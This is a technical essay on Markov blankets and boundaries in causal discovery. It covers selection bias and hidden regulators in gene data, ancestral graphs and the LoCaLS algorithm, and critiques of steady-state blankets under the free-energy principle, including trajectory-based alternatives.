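In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that we should expect agents to have several boundaries. He is responding to another philosopher, Jakob Hohwy, who uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind ends at the body's sensory receptors and at the outgoing signals in the spinal cord. On Hohwy's view, a notebook can't be part of someone's mind because it lies outside this blanket. Clark replies that in living things the Markov property "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary".

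Clark argues that the boundary isn't unique, starting from the fact that blankets are nested. A cell has one, and so do the organ and the animal it belongs to. Clark thinks none of these is privileged in itself and that our explanatory purposes determine which we emphasise. A surgeon replacing the lens of an eye may care about the interface between the lens and the nerves, while the patient may never think of it. A spider's web lies outside its body but inside the system that keeps it alive, and Clark thinks a notebook can play the same role for a person.

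Clark uses insects that change form to argue that the boundary isn't stationary. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes eat different food and move differently, so no single stable blanket lasts for the animal's whole life, but the animal survives the change. Clark suggests that people are similar, because they acquire and abandon tools such as spectacles and notebooks, and that an agent is an ongoing process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary.

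Hohwy objects that this multiplies agents, because a person with a notebook and the same person without it would be two overlapping agents. Clark answers that this follows only if an agent must be identical to one fixed set of boundaries. Someone who loses their spectacles remains the same agent with a different boundary.

This is a plausible account of organisms, but the duplicated sensors involve a different kind of multiplicity. A cell's blanket and an animal's blanket enclose different things, so each can be correct for its own target. The fire alarm has several boundaries for the same target, and a search can return {S′}, which doesn't influence the alarm at all. An explanatory purpose can determine whether we are asking about the cell or the animal, but not whether the panel triggers the alarm. Only an experiment could settle that, for example by changing the panel and seeing that the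 alarm stays silent.

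## Gene-expression data: hidden regulators and the selection of surviving cells

The fire alarm example had more than one Markov boundary, but its analyst had recorded every relevant variable in every case. Laboratories that measure gene activity can rarely record everything that regulates the genes, and the cells they measure are mostly the ones that grew fastest.

### Three genes that don't influence one another

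*Local Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with three genes, A, B and C. The example builds on one from *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij, 2022).

A laboratory grows cells for several generations to get enough genetic material, and the faster-growing cells soon dominate the population. A cell's growth, S, depends on genes A and B, which back each other up in the same process. An unrecorded regulator, L, drives both B and C. It might be the activity of a protein that switches genes on, which standard expression assays don't measure. The arrows run

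A → S ← B ← L → C,

so no gene influences any other.

Suppose that each gene is either on or off. A and L are each on in half of the cells, independently of each other, and B and C each match L in 90% of cells. A cell grows fast if A or B is on, and only fast-growing cells reach the assay. (This cut-off is only slightly exaggerated. If fast cells divide ten times while slow cells divide five times, the slow cells shrink from 25% of the population to about 1%.)

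| Pair | Correlation in all cells | Correlation in the assay |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.50 |
| B and C | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0 | −0.31 |

Selection produces the correlation between A and B. If A is off in a cell that reached the assay, B must be on, because a cell with both off would have grown slowly. S is a collider, and sampling only fast-growing cells conditions on it, just as enrolling only feverish patients makes two unrelated infections correlated.

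The unrecorded regulator produces the correlation between B and C, which exists across all cells, not just the survivors. A and C are correlated only because selection links A to B and the regulator links B to C. Once B is known, A gives no further information about C, so the assay data fit the chain A → B → C perfectly. An analyst who ignored both mechanisms could conclude that A regulates B and, through B, C.

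### Knocking out a gene doesn't remove the selection

The usual remedy for a hidden common cause is an experiment. If experimenters switch B on or off directly, C is on in half of the assayed cells either way, which correctly shows that B doesn't affect C.

The same experiment on A gives a false result:

| Experiment | B is on in | C is on in |
|---|---|---|
| A switched on in every cell | 50% of assayed cells | 50% of assayed cells |
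| A knocked out in every cell | 100% of assayed cells | 82% of assayed cells |

Knocking out A only stops cells without B from growing fast enough to reach the assay, but this makes A appear to suppress both of the other genes. Versteeg and colleagues point out that randomisation rules out hidden common causes but not selection bias, because selection happens after the intervention. Measuring the cells before they multiplied would solve the problem, but the laboratory had to grow them to get enough material.

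### Selection can look like a hidden cause

An analyst may also be unable to tell which mechanism produced a dependence. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, start with four independent, normally distributed variables and keep only the cases in which

X1 − 2·X2 + 3·X3 − 4·X4

lies between 3 and 10. This leaves about a quarter of the cases, and in those every pair is correlated. The correlation between X3 and X4, for example, is 0.57 (a figure calculated from their settings).

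They compare this with a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman studied, in which one unmeasured factor drives four variables. The covariance of each pair is then proportional to the product of the factor's effects on the two variables, so

cov(X1, X3) · cov(X2, X4) = cov(X1, X4) · cov(X2, X3),

because both sides contain the same four effects. The selected data satisfy this equation too. Selecting on a weighted sum of independent variables gives each pair a covariance proportional to the product of their weights, so the weights play the part of the effects.

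In this example, the signs of the covariances would distinguish selection from a hidden factor. With one hidden factor, the product of the three covariances among any three variables is positive, because the factor's effect on each variable appears in it twice. With selection on a single interval, the product is negative. But if the selection kept the cases with very high or very low sums and dropped those in the middle, the product would be positive, and the covariances would be exactly those of a hidden factor.

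Dai and colleagues show that such equations still carry information about both the causes and the selection. They have to assume that the system was linear and normally distributed before selection, and that selection acted on weighted sums of the variables.

### A hidden regulator enlarges the boundary

Even without selection, an unrecorded variable changes which genes belong in a boundary. Suppose that a regulator L drives genes T and A, and that gene B also drives A:

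T ← L → A ← B.

The boundary of T is {L} if the data include L and {A, B} if they don't. A belongs because it is evidence about L, and B belongs because, like a co-parent, it helps to interpret that evidence.

Suppose L, B and the noise in T and A each have variance 1, and every effect has size 1. T and B are then uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given A is −0.32. Knowing L would remove half of the variance of T, while knowing A removes a sixth and knowing both A and B removes a quarter. B therefore helps predict T once A is known, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

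More hidden regulators can bring in more distant genes. Suppose that there is a row of them, each driving two neighbouring genes:

T ← L1 → A1 ← L2 → A2 ← L3 → A3 ← …

T is independent of A2 and of every gene further along. But conditioning on A1 makes T depend on A2, conditioning on both makes it depend on A3, and so on. With every effect and variance equal to 1 again, the dependences are:

| Gene | Partial correlation with T, given the genes in between | Samples needed |
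|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.41 | about 50 |
| A2 | 0.16 | about 310 |
| A3 | 0.061 | about 2,100 |
| A4 | 0.023 | about 15,000 |
| A5 | 0.009 | about 100,000 |

The last column uses the same formula as for Kennaway's controllers, and the signs of the correlations alternate. With unlimited data, the boundary of T contains the whole row, however long it is. With 1,000 samples, a search would usually stop after A2, so the apparent edge of the system would depend on the sample size.

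The row of genes also can't be divided into an inside and an outside. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*, speed up causal discovery by splitting the variables into two groups that are independent given a third. They find these splits with a graph that joins two variables whenever one is in the other's boundary. In the row, every gene is in the boundary of every other, so no such split exists. Friston's partition into internal, external and blanket states is a split of this kind, so it can't be applied to the row unless the analyst leaves some genes out.

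Hidden common causes are hard to avoid because even a snapshot of every variable leaves out their past states, which may have influenced several of the measured values.

### Ancestral graphs

An ordinary causal graph of the recorded variables can't represent these patterns. Ali and Richardson (2002), in *Markov Equivalence Classes for Maximal Ancestral Graphs*, explain why with an imaginary trial. Doctors randomly assign AIDS patients to the drug AZT, and later randomly assign them to a second drug, AP. AZT gives some patients an infection, PCP, but has no effect on their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. AP does affect the count. The patients' underlying health, H, which nobody records, affects both the infection and the count:

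AZT → PCP ← H → CD4 ← AP.

A search limited to ordinary graphs that contain only the four recorded variables and follow the correct time order would add an arrow from AZT to CD4, although AZT has no effect on the CD4 count. No loop-free graph of these four variables implies exactly the independences in the data.

Ancestral graphs solve this problem with two additional kinds of edge. In the definitions below, "influences" includes indirect influence, and "selection" means whether a case enters the data:

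- A directed edge, X → Y, means that X influences Y or selection, and that Y influences neither X nor selection.
- A bidirected edge, X ↔ Y, means that neither variable influences the other or selection. The usual explanation is a hidden common cause.
- An undirected edge, X — Y, means that each variable influences the other or selection. Two variables can't influence each other in a system without loops, so an undirected edge always involves selection.

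An ancestral graph is maximal if it has an edge between every two variables that no set of other recorded variables makes independent. The rules for blocking a path are the same as for ordinary graphs, but a bidirected edge has an arrowhead at both ends, so it can help make the variable at either end a collider.

The trial becomes AZT → PCP ↔ CD4 ← AP, which implies the right independences without mentioning H.

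Applying the definitions to the three genes gives

A — B → C.

The edge between A and B is undirected because both influence growth, and therefore selection. B and C have a hidden common cause, which would normally produce B ↔ C, but because B influences selection, the definition requires a directed edge from B to C. B does not regulate C, although the arrow would ordinarily mean that it does.

A district is a set of variables connected by bidirected edges. In the row of hidden regulators, T and all the other genes form one district.

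### The boundary with hidden variables and selection

Li and colleagues define the boundary of a variable in a maximal ancestral graph as the union of four groups. To see all four, add three genes to the example. D drives C, a second hidden regulator drives both C and E, and F drives E. None of the three affects growth. The graph is then

A — B → C ↔ E ← F, with D → C,

and the boundary of B is {A, C, D, E, F}:

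| Group | Members for gene B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, children and undirected neighbours of the target | A, C | A also affects growth, and C shares a hidden regulator with B |
| Other parents of the target's children | D | D helps to interpret C |
| The districts of the target and of its children | E | E shares a hidden regulator with C, so it also helps to interpret C |
| Parents of every variable in those districts | F | F helps to interpret E |

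B has no district here, because a variable with an undirected edge can't also have a bidirected one. In the simpler example, T has a district that contains A, and the fourth group then adds B. Without hidden common causes or selection, only directed edges remain, and the four groups reduce to parents, children and co-parents.

None of the five genes in B's boundary influences B, and B influences none of them.

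Total conditioning finds this boundary without modification. Li and colleagues prove that, if the data satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness for the ancestral graph, X is in the boundary of T exactly when the two are dependent given all the other recorded variables. This holds because conditioning on all the other variables blocks every path that has a non-collider between its ends and opens every path whose intermediate variables are all colliders. The four groups contain exactly the variables that are connected to T by an edge or by such a collider path.

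The boundary therefore still works as a Markov boundary should, because once the activity of A, C, D, E and F is known, the other recorded genes would not improve the prediction of B. But this holds only for cells that have been through the same culture. In fresh cells, A would carry no information about B. Finding the members that stay useful when conditions change usually takes experiments.

The boundary can also help to estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome from passive data. An analyst usually has to adjust for a set of other variables that removes the non-causal connections between the treatment and the outcome. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, prove that if any set of the recorded variables is suitable, some set inside the outcome's boundary is too, even when there are hidden variables. They assume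 that neither the treatment nor the outcome influences the variables available for adjustment. With 20 such variables there are about a million possible sets, but if only six are in the boundary, there are 64 sets to search.

The interpretation of the boundary as an interface no longer holds. Suppose that T is the activity in a crow's brain and L is an alarm call, which a second crow also hears. A is the second crow's flight, and B is an injury to its wing. If the researchers recorded the call, the boundary of T is {L}, a sensory input. If they didn't, the boundary is {A, B}, and interpreting it as an interface would put the edge of the first crow at the second crow's wing. Each boundary is correct for the variables recorded and allows the best prediction of T from them.

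### What a local search can orient

Distinguishing sensors from effectors requires knowing the directions of the edges as well as the boundary. In 1995, Peter Spirtes and co-authors published FCI ("fast causal inference"), a method that finds these directions and allows for both hidden variables and selection, but maps the entire graph. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Yu, Li and Liu, 2016), every method of this kind that allowed for hidden variables in a single dataset still mapped the entire graph. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm that explores only the area around one target, but it assumes there is no selection.

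Li and colleagues remove that assumption in their algorithm, LoCaLS. For a target T, it runs as follows:

1. Put T on a waiting list.
2. Take a variable X from the list and find its boundary by total conditioning.
3. Run a method such as FCI on X and its boundary alone.
4. Keep the edges at X, the colliders at X, and certain paths of colliders that start at X. Discard the rest.
5. Use standard rules to work out the direction of more edges.
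6. Add to the list any variables that could still help to orient the edges at T.
7. Stop when every edge at T is settled or the list is empty.

Step 4 is necessary because part of the local graph may be wrong. Two members of the boundary may look directly connected only because the variable that separates them lies outside it. The search can also miss a collider at X. If two causes of X become independent only after conditioning on a variable outside the boundary, the local data cannot show that both arrows point into X. LoCaLS can recover some of this information by examining other variables in later rounds.

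With error-free tests and a faithful distribution, LoCaLS learns as much about the edges at the target T as a search of the whole graph would. In an example with 12 recorded variables, it had to examine only three to settle every edge at T.

But a search of the whole graph may not reveal much either. For the original three genes, the edges A — B → C imply the same independences as A → B → C or A ← B → C, so either method would find the two edges but leave both ends of each undetermined.

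Settled edges can also be misleading. In the 12-variable example, T has undirected edges to A and D, and arrows to K and E. The undirected edges imply that T influences selection, so every edge at T must have a plain end there, whatever T's relation to the other variable. The arrows therefore show only that K and E influence neither T nor selection. A hidden common cause of T and K would give the same arrow. Li and colleagues describe LoCaLS as identifying the target's direct causes and effects, but the edges don't support that claim when the target influences selection.

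Under these definitions, an arrowhead pointing into X means that X doesn't influence selection. If X has one, an arrow from X to Y can only mean that X influences Y. In a Y-structure, two independent variables both point into X, and X points to Y. Versteeg and colleagues prove that finding an extended form of this pattern is enough to conclude that X influences Y, even under selection. The arrowheads into X help to explain why.

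A method that uses independence tests to establish a causal relation under selection needs at least four variables. Versteeg and colleagues used a computer to check every possible graph of three variables and found that three are not enough, even if the analyst knows that one of them can't be an effect of the others. A popular three-variable method sometimes gets the direction of causation backwards.

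### How well LoCaLS performs

Li and colleagues tested LoCaLS on random linear systems with 20 to 200 variables, of which 5% were hidden and 5% determined selection. Each dataset had 1,000 samples, drawn from the cases ranked between 50% and 90% on a selection score. With 200 variables, LoCaLS needed fewer than 1,000 independence tests, while most other methods needed several thousand to tens of thousands. Around the target, it was more accurate than the existing local methods and about as accurate as the global ones, or better. Every method became less accurate as the graphs became denser or contained more selection variables.

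These simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions, including linearity and normally distributed noise, which suit partial correlations. Real gene data are a harder test because nobody knows the true graph. In 118 measurements of 33 genes from the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, LoCaLS mostly connected the target genes to others in the same biochemical pathway, which agrees with earlier analyses.

The larger test used melanoma cells, some of which had one gene perturbed. Li and colleagues learned the edges around the gene B2M from the unperturbed cells only. They counted an edge's causal direction as validated if perturbing the supposed cause significantly changed the distribution of the supposed effect. They compared LoCaLS with L-MARVEL, a global method that also allows for hidden variables and selection, and GraN-LCS, a local method that allows for neither:

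| Condition | LoCaLS | L-MARVEL | GraN-LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown with T cells | 91% validated, 13 seconds | 54%, 29 minutes | 33%, 36 minutes |
| Treated with interferon-γ | 70%, 52 seconds | 52%, 14 minutes | 33%, 31 minutes |
| Control | 57%, 5 seconds | 50%, 20 seconds | 47%, 32 minutes |

The speed advantage is clear, but the validation rates are weaker evidence than they look. They measure only the share of predictions that hold up, so a method could score well by making a few safe predictions and missing most of the real connections. Interpreting them also requires knowing how often perturbing a randomly chosen gene would change B2M, because with thousands of cells even a tiny change can be statistically significant.

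More seriously, knocking out a gene doesn't remove selection, so the perturbed cells may share the bias that the method is supposed to handle. The risk is greatest for the cells grown with T cells, where LoCaLS has its highest score. T cells kill melanoma cells, and B2M helps them recognise their targets, so B2M probably affects which cells survive to be measured. Perturbing another gene that affects survival could change the distribution of B2M among the survivors without regulating it, just as knocking out A changed B and C in the three-gene example. The test would count an edge between that gene and B2M as validated. Counting the cells that died and measuring their B2M activity before the T cells arrived would help to distinguish regulation from selection.

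### Agents that survived

Data on agents usually come from those that survived. Biologists measure living animals, and a study of firms is likely to leave out those that went bankrupt. This selection can create dependences between an agent and its surroundings that look like the result of sensing.

Suppose that half of the animals in a region enter the winter with large fat reserves, and half of the valleys have a hard winter, independently of the reserves. An animal always survives unless it has small reserves in a hard valley, where its risk of dying is d. In spring, researchers measure the survivors:

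| Risk of dying, d | Animals that die overall | Correlation of reserves with hard winters among survivors | Survivors needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0.50 | about 30 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.17 | about 280 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.03 | about 11,000 |

In the example, the survivors of hard winters have larger reserves even though no animal predicts the winter. The effect is strong when selection is severe, and nearly undetectable in a small study when selection is mild.

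Selection also changes the boundary. If reserves affect survival directly, their boundary includes everything else that affects survival directly, such as the winter, predators and disease, even if these neither act on the reserves nor respond to them. The statistical criterion would therefore include possible causes of an animal's death in the animal's boundary.

Selection affects the directions of the edges more. An edge is undirected when both of its variables influence selection, so if every measured part of an agent contributes to its survival, the ancestral graph contains only undirected edges. Suppose an animal's eye influences its brain, its brain influences its muscles, and its muscles help it escape predators. All three influence survival, so the graph among survivors is eye — brain — muscle. Independence tests on such data cannot show which is the sensor and which is the effector,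 however many survivors the researchers measure. The direction of influence is therefore hardest to recover from survivors for the parts that an agent most needs to persist.

A defender of Friston's approach could reply that the free-energy principle is a theory of systems that persist, so survivors are the right population to study. That is a fair reply for prediction, because the dependences among survivors are real and the boundary does screen off the other recorded variables. But it doesn't justify the partition into sensory and active states, which depends on the direction of influence.

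Selection had the opposite effect in Andersen's sea slugs. Evolution favoured animals whose ion pumps cancelled the influence of salinity, which hid a real connection. Both effects can occur in the same animal, since evolution can hide some of its connections to the world while recent deaths create false ones.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring animals before the danger. If they weigh every animal in autumn and include those that later die, winter deaths no longer determine which animals are in the sample. But the animals weighed in autumn have already survived earlier dangers, so this method only prevents selection by dangers that come after the first measurement.

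A simulation gives researchers more control because they can record every run in which a candidate agent fell apart. This helps only if the search uses those runs. An algorithm that picks out patterns because they lasted introduces the same selection, even if the simulation recorded everything.

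## Out-of-equilibrium systems: boundaries in the wiring that snapshots do not show

If each run is recorded at only one moment, its past states act as latent variables, even when every variable is measured. This is a serious problem for Friston's partition, because the usual argument for it starts from a system's wiring, while a search uses only the measurements.

The wiring is called sparse coupling, and it means that the inside and the outside affect each other only through a blanket. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) illustrates it with a single cell, where the internal states are those within the cell, the surface of the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath it, which move the cell, are active. Each group of variables responds directly to only some of the others:

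| Group | Responds to |
|---|---|
| External | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory | external, sensory, active |
| Active | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal |

Many such systems eventually reach a steady state, in which individual variables keep changing but the probability of finding the system in any given state does not. According to much of the literature on the free-energy principle, the internal and external variables should then be independent given the sensory and active ones, all measured at the same moment. A set of sensory and active variables that meets this condition is a steady-state blanket.

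### Why sparse coupling seems to be enough

In a loop-free graph, a variable's parents, children and co-parents always screen it off from the rest. This theorem doesn't cover an agent and its surroundings, which form a loop because the agent's actions change the world and the world changes what the agent senses. Sparse coupling similarly limits which variables influence which, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same screening off when the coupling contains loops.

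Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) set out a better argument, from physics, in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, then test how far it extends. The argument applies to systems at thermal equilibrium, where every change happens as often as its reverse, so a film of the system would look the same run backwards.

1. At equilibrium, the probability of a state depends only on its energy E, and is proportional to exp(−βE), where β is larger at lower temperatures.
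2. If the inside x and the outside y interact only with the blanket b, no part of the energy involves both, so E = E1(x, b) + E2(b, y).
3. The exponential of a sum is a product. For any fixed b, the probability is therefore a function of x multiplied by a function of y, which makes x and y independent given b.

At equilibrium, loops in the wiring are not a problem. But an organism that takes in food and gives off heat is not at equilibrium, and the conditional independencies in its steady-state distribution are not guaranteed to match its wiring.

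### A blanket variable that drives both sides

A system with three variables is enough to show what goes wrong. The blanket b has some memory of its previous value, and it drives both the inside x and the outside y, which never influence each other:

b(t) = 0.5 · b(t−1) + noise

x(t) = b(t−1) + noise

y(t) = b(t−1) + noise.

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the steady state, b has variance 4/3 and a correlation of 0.5 with its own previous value. Given b(t), b(t−1) therefore has variance 4/3 × (1 − 0.25) = 1. Given b(t), x(t) and y(t) each vary by this remaining variation in b(t−1) plus their own noise, so their covariance is 1, their variances are 2, and their partial correlation is 0.5.

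An analyst with about 30 snapshots would detect this dependence and conclude that b is not a blanket. The present value of b explains very little of the dependence, since the correlation between x and y is 0.57 without conditioning on b. Conditioning on b(t−1) instead makes the partial correlation exactly zero, because b(t−1) is the common cause of x and y.

A single earlier value is enough only because x and y have no memory. If each of them also keeps half of its own previous value, the influence of b builds up over many steps, and the analyst has to go further back:

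| Values of b that the analyst knows | Partial correlation of x(t) and y(t) |
|---|---|
| b(t) | 0.64 |
| b(t) and b(t−1) | 0.31 |
| b(t) back to b(t−2) | 0.10 |
| b(t) back to b(t−3) | 0.03 |

Only the complete history of b removes the dependence entirely.

### The critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai

A defender of steady-state blankets could object that the three-variable system isn't much like an agent, because nothing in it acts on the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, give an example with the full wiring. They point out that the literature had used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, sparse coupling and independence in the steady state, and prove that neither implies the other.

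Their example has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each tends to return to its average, and each of the eight influences that sparse coupling allows has a strength of −2/3. From the matrices they give, the correlation between the internal and external variables is 0.44, and it falls only to 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. About 340 independent snapshots would be enough to detect this remaining correlation.

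When Biehl and colleagues vary one of the strengths and hold the others fixed, the remaining dependence vanishes only at a few isolated values. The steady-state blanket here is therefore an independence that requires exact parameter values, so the measure-zero argument for faithfulness counts against it. An analyst who assumes faithfulness should expect not to find such a blanket.

They also construct a system in which the internal and external variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are exactly independent given the other two variables. A search on snapshots of this system would find a boundary between the internal and external variables despite their direct influence on each other.

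### Which influences break the blanket

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, work out how large the remaining dependence is in linear systems with weak influences. Write C(y, s) for the strength with which the sensory variable s acts on the external variable y, and similarly for the other pairs, with x internal and a active. With one variable of each kind and equal noise in all of them, their expansion gives a partial correlation between x and y of approximately

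¼ · [C(y, s) · C(x, s) + C(y, a) · C(x, a)].

Each product belongs to a blanket variable that acts on both sides, as b does in the three-variable system. The general expansion also has terms with the opposite sign for blanket variables on which both sides act. In an equilibrium system with equal noise, influences are equal in both directions, so the two kinds of term cancel. In the sensory–active wiring, the inside doesn't act on s and the outside doesn't act on a, so there are no opposite-sign terms to cancel the contributions of the common causes.

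The formula also indicates when the failure matters in practice. The figures below come from solving Biehl and colleagues' four-variable system exactly, with all eight influences set to the same positive strength:

| Strength of each influence | Partial correlation of inside and outside | Independent snapshots needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 280,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | about 16,000 |
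| 0.4 | 0.10 | about 770 |

Doubling the strengths roughly quadruples the dependence. A weakly coupled system therefore has something close to a steady-state blanket, and a search with a modest sample would report one. But the same search would miss many weak direct influences, so a blanket it reports in such a system is poor evidence about the wiring.

The 2021 paper finds exceptions. If influence runs around the loop in only one direction, no blanket variable acts on both sides and the leading terms vanish, but a dependence generally returns when the influences are stronger. If all the influences between groups are perfectly symmetric, the blanket remains even when they are stronger. Aguilera and colleagues argue that such symmetry is rare in living things, which typically affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them.

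The derivation of the free-energy principle also assumes that solenoidal flow doesn't cross between the groups of variables. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates without changing the probability of any state, much as cars on a busy roundabout keep moving while the number at each point stays about the same. Aguilera and colleagues show that, in weakly coupled linear systems, this assumption again requires symmetric influences between the groups.

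Biehl and colleagues also find that one version of the condition, combined with sparse coupling, implies that the internal variables don't respond directly to the sensory ones, and the external variables don't respond directly to the active ones. The four groups then form a chain, external – sensory – active – internal, which makes it doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are the right names for the middle two.

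### Two nonlinear systems

According to the *Knitting* paper, Friston answered the 2021 critique by arguing that linear systems describe living things poorly. The paper therefore tested two well-known nonlinear systems that are far from equilibrium. Conor Heins, one of its authors, had also co-written a defence of blankets against the earlier critique.

They measured the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, which is how much an observer who already knows the blanket's state learns about one by observing the other. It is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds.

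The Lorenz system is a set of three equations with chaotic behavior, originally a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. The experiment used two copies, each with one variable linked to the other copy. These two linking variables formed the blanket. The remaining two variables in one copy formed the inside, and those in the other copy formed the outside. Friston, Heins and others had earlier found a Markov blanket in this system by replacing its steady-state distribution with a normal one.

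Aguilera and colleagues ran 10 million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the distribution without that replacement, by dividing the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins. The conditional mutual information was above zero when the copies were linked and close to zero when they were not.

The unlinked copies are an important check because sparse cells can produce spurious dependences, and 25 bins in six dimensions make about 244 million cells, many more than there were trajectories. The earlier paper was right about its approximation, and its authors did not claim that the real system had a blanket. A normal distribution captures only pairwise correlations, so this kind of approximation can miss a dependence, just as partial correlation misses a parity rule.

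The other system, the kinetic Ising model, avoids the estimation problem. It is a network of units that are each either +1 or −1. At each step, one unit takes a new value at random, with probabilities that depend on a weighted sum of the previous values of the units connected to it. The network had only six units, so the authors could calculate the steady-state distribution exactly. They compared three settings, with sparse coupling in all of them:

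| Weights of the connections | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| all equal | yes |
| random, with a positive average | no |
| random, with an average of zero | no |

They used entropy production as the distance from equilibrium, which here measures how easily an observer could tell a film of the network from the same film played backwards. They repeated the calculation for 10,000 random networks at a range of temperatures.

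With equal weights, both the entropy production and the conditional mutual information were zero, as the energy argument predicts. Both were positive with random weights, where the weight from one unit to another generally differed from the weight in the opposite direction. Networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. The effect was largest near the point where the network changes from disordered to ordered behaviour.

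This association appears in one kind of network and is not a general law. A system can have a blanket and still be out of equilibrium if influences are symmetric between the groups but asymmetric within one of them. Both systems have only six variables, and the authors acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

### The reply from large systems

The fullest defence of steady-state blankets accepts that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee them. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive the exact condition for systems whose steady state is normally distributed. They assume sparse coupling, and also that no solenoidal flow links the external and sensory variables to the active and internal ones. The blanket then exists if and only if

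Q(external, sensory) · H(sensory, internal) = 0,

where Q gives the strength of the solenoidal flow between two variables, and H is zero when two variables are independent given all the others. For a single external variable and a single internal one, the left-hand side is a sum over the sensory variables. A sensory variable contributes only if it circulates with the outside and also depends statistically on the inside.

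They argue that such variables should be rare in a large system with local interactions. If each variable interacts with only a few others, most entries of Q and H are zero, and the probability that two such lists have a nonzero entry in the same place approaches zero as the lists grow. Large systems would therefore usually have blankets, and failures in small systems would be weak evidence about large ones.

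This holds if the nonzero entries fall at random. If 1,000 sensory variables each had a 1% chance of circulating with a given external variable and, independently, a 1% chance of depending on a given internal one, the expected number that did both would be 0.1. But physical interactions are mostly between things that are close together. If a membrane is one molecule thick, the same molecules touch the outside and the inside, so the overlaps are concentrated at the boundary. A thicker blanket, with separate outer and inner layers, would avoid this for direct contacts. Heins and Da Costa say that the argument depends on prior assumptions about real systems, and they leave testing it on realistic models to future work.

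Even where the reply succeeds, the steady-state boundary differs from the wiring. Heins and Da Costa show that, under their conditions, active variables are independent of external ones given the rest, and sensory variables are independent of internal ones given the rest. In snapshots, the four groups form the chain external – sensory – active – internal, although in the wiring active variables directly affect external ones and sensory variables directly affect internal ones.

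A search for the boundary of the internal variables would therefore return only the active variables (the agent's effectors) and miss its sensors, even though the partition is exactly right and the data are unlimited.

### Blankets made of whole trajectories

The other reply replaces snapshots with paths, the complete histories of the variables. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the 2021 critique's derivations are largely correct and that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a path-based version restores the principle's explanatory power.

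Conditioning on the whole history of a trajectory blanket makes the history of the inside independent of the history of the outside. In the three-variable system, b is such a blanket, because the inside and outside become independent once b is known at every step.

Sparse coupling does guarantee a trajectory blanket, provided that the noise in each group is independent and the starting states don't already link inside and outside. The probability of a complete history is a product of four factors for every step, one for each group:

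| Factor for the next value of | Depends on the current values of |
|---|---|
| External | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory | external, sensory, active |
| Active | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal |

When the sensory and active histories are fixed, the factors in the top two rows vary only with the external history, and those in the bottom two only with the internal history. The product is therefore a function of the external history times a function of the internal history, so the two are independent given the sensory and active histories. This step resembles the energy argument, but it holds at any distance from equilibrium. It also allows loops, because influence always runs from one moment to the next.

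*The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) proves a general version for processes in continuous time. A boundary path separates two other paths if and only if, for almost every course the boundary might take, the joint probability of the other two splits into a product of this kind. The theorem gives a precise test for a proposed trajectory blanket.

### Why the split between sensory and active variables matters

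The proof requires that no blanket variable respond to both external and internal paths. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) includes this rule in the definition, in which external paths affect only themselves and sensory paths, and internal paths affect only themselves and active paths. If a blanket variable responded to both, its factor would contain both histories, and the product would not generally split into an external part and an internal part.

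The smallest example reverses the arrows of the three-variable system. Let x and y be independent noise with variance 1 at every step, and let the blanket respond to both of them:

b(t) = x(t−1) + y(t−1) + noise.

The blanket is now a collider, and the partial correlation of x(t−1) and y(t−1) given b(t) is −0.5. Comparing x and y at the same moment, the two systems fail in opposite ways:

| Role of the blanket variable | Partial correlation given its present value | Partial correlation given its whole history |
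|---|---|---|
| It acts on both sides | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both sides act on it | 0 | −0.5 |

In this sense, conditioning on more of the past can make a boundary worse.

Skin temperature is a realistic case, because the body warms the skin from inside and the air warms or cools it from outside. Given a complete record of the temperature at one point on the skin, body heat and air temperature are dependent, so this single variable can't be a trajectory blanket. Measuring an outer and an inner layer would give a trajectory blanket if the air acted directly only on the outer layer and the body only on the inner one. The outer layer would then be a sensory variable and the inner layer an active one. Whether a system has a trajectory blanket can depend on how finely researchers measure its surface.

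### Finding a trajectory blanket in data

Time order helps to tell sensors from effectors, which snapshots can't do. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (Mogensen, 2023) studies tests of whether the past of one process helps to predict the next value of another when the pasts of certain other processes are already known. Economists call this Granger causality, and the related idea in continuous time is local independence.

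This relation has a direction, unlike ordinary conditional independence. In principle, a sensory variable is one whose next value depends on the past of the outside, given the past of everything else, and an active variable is one whose next value depends on the past of the inside.

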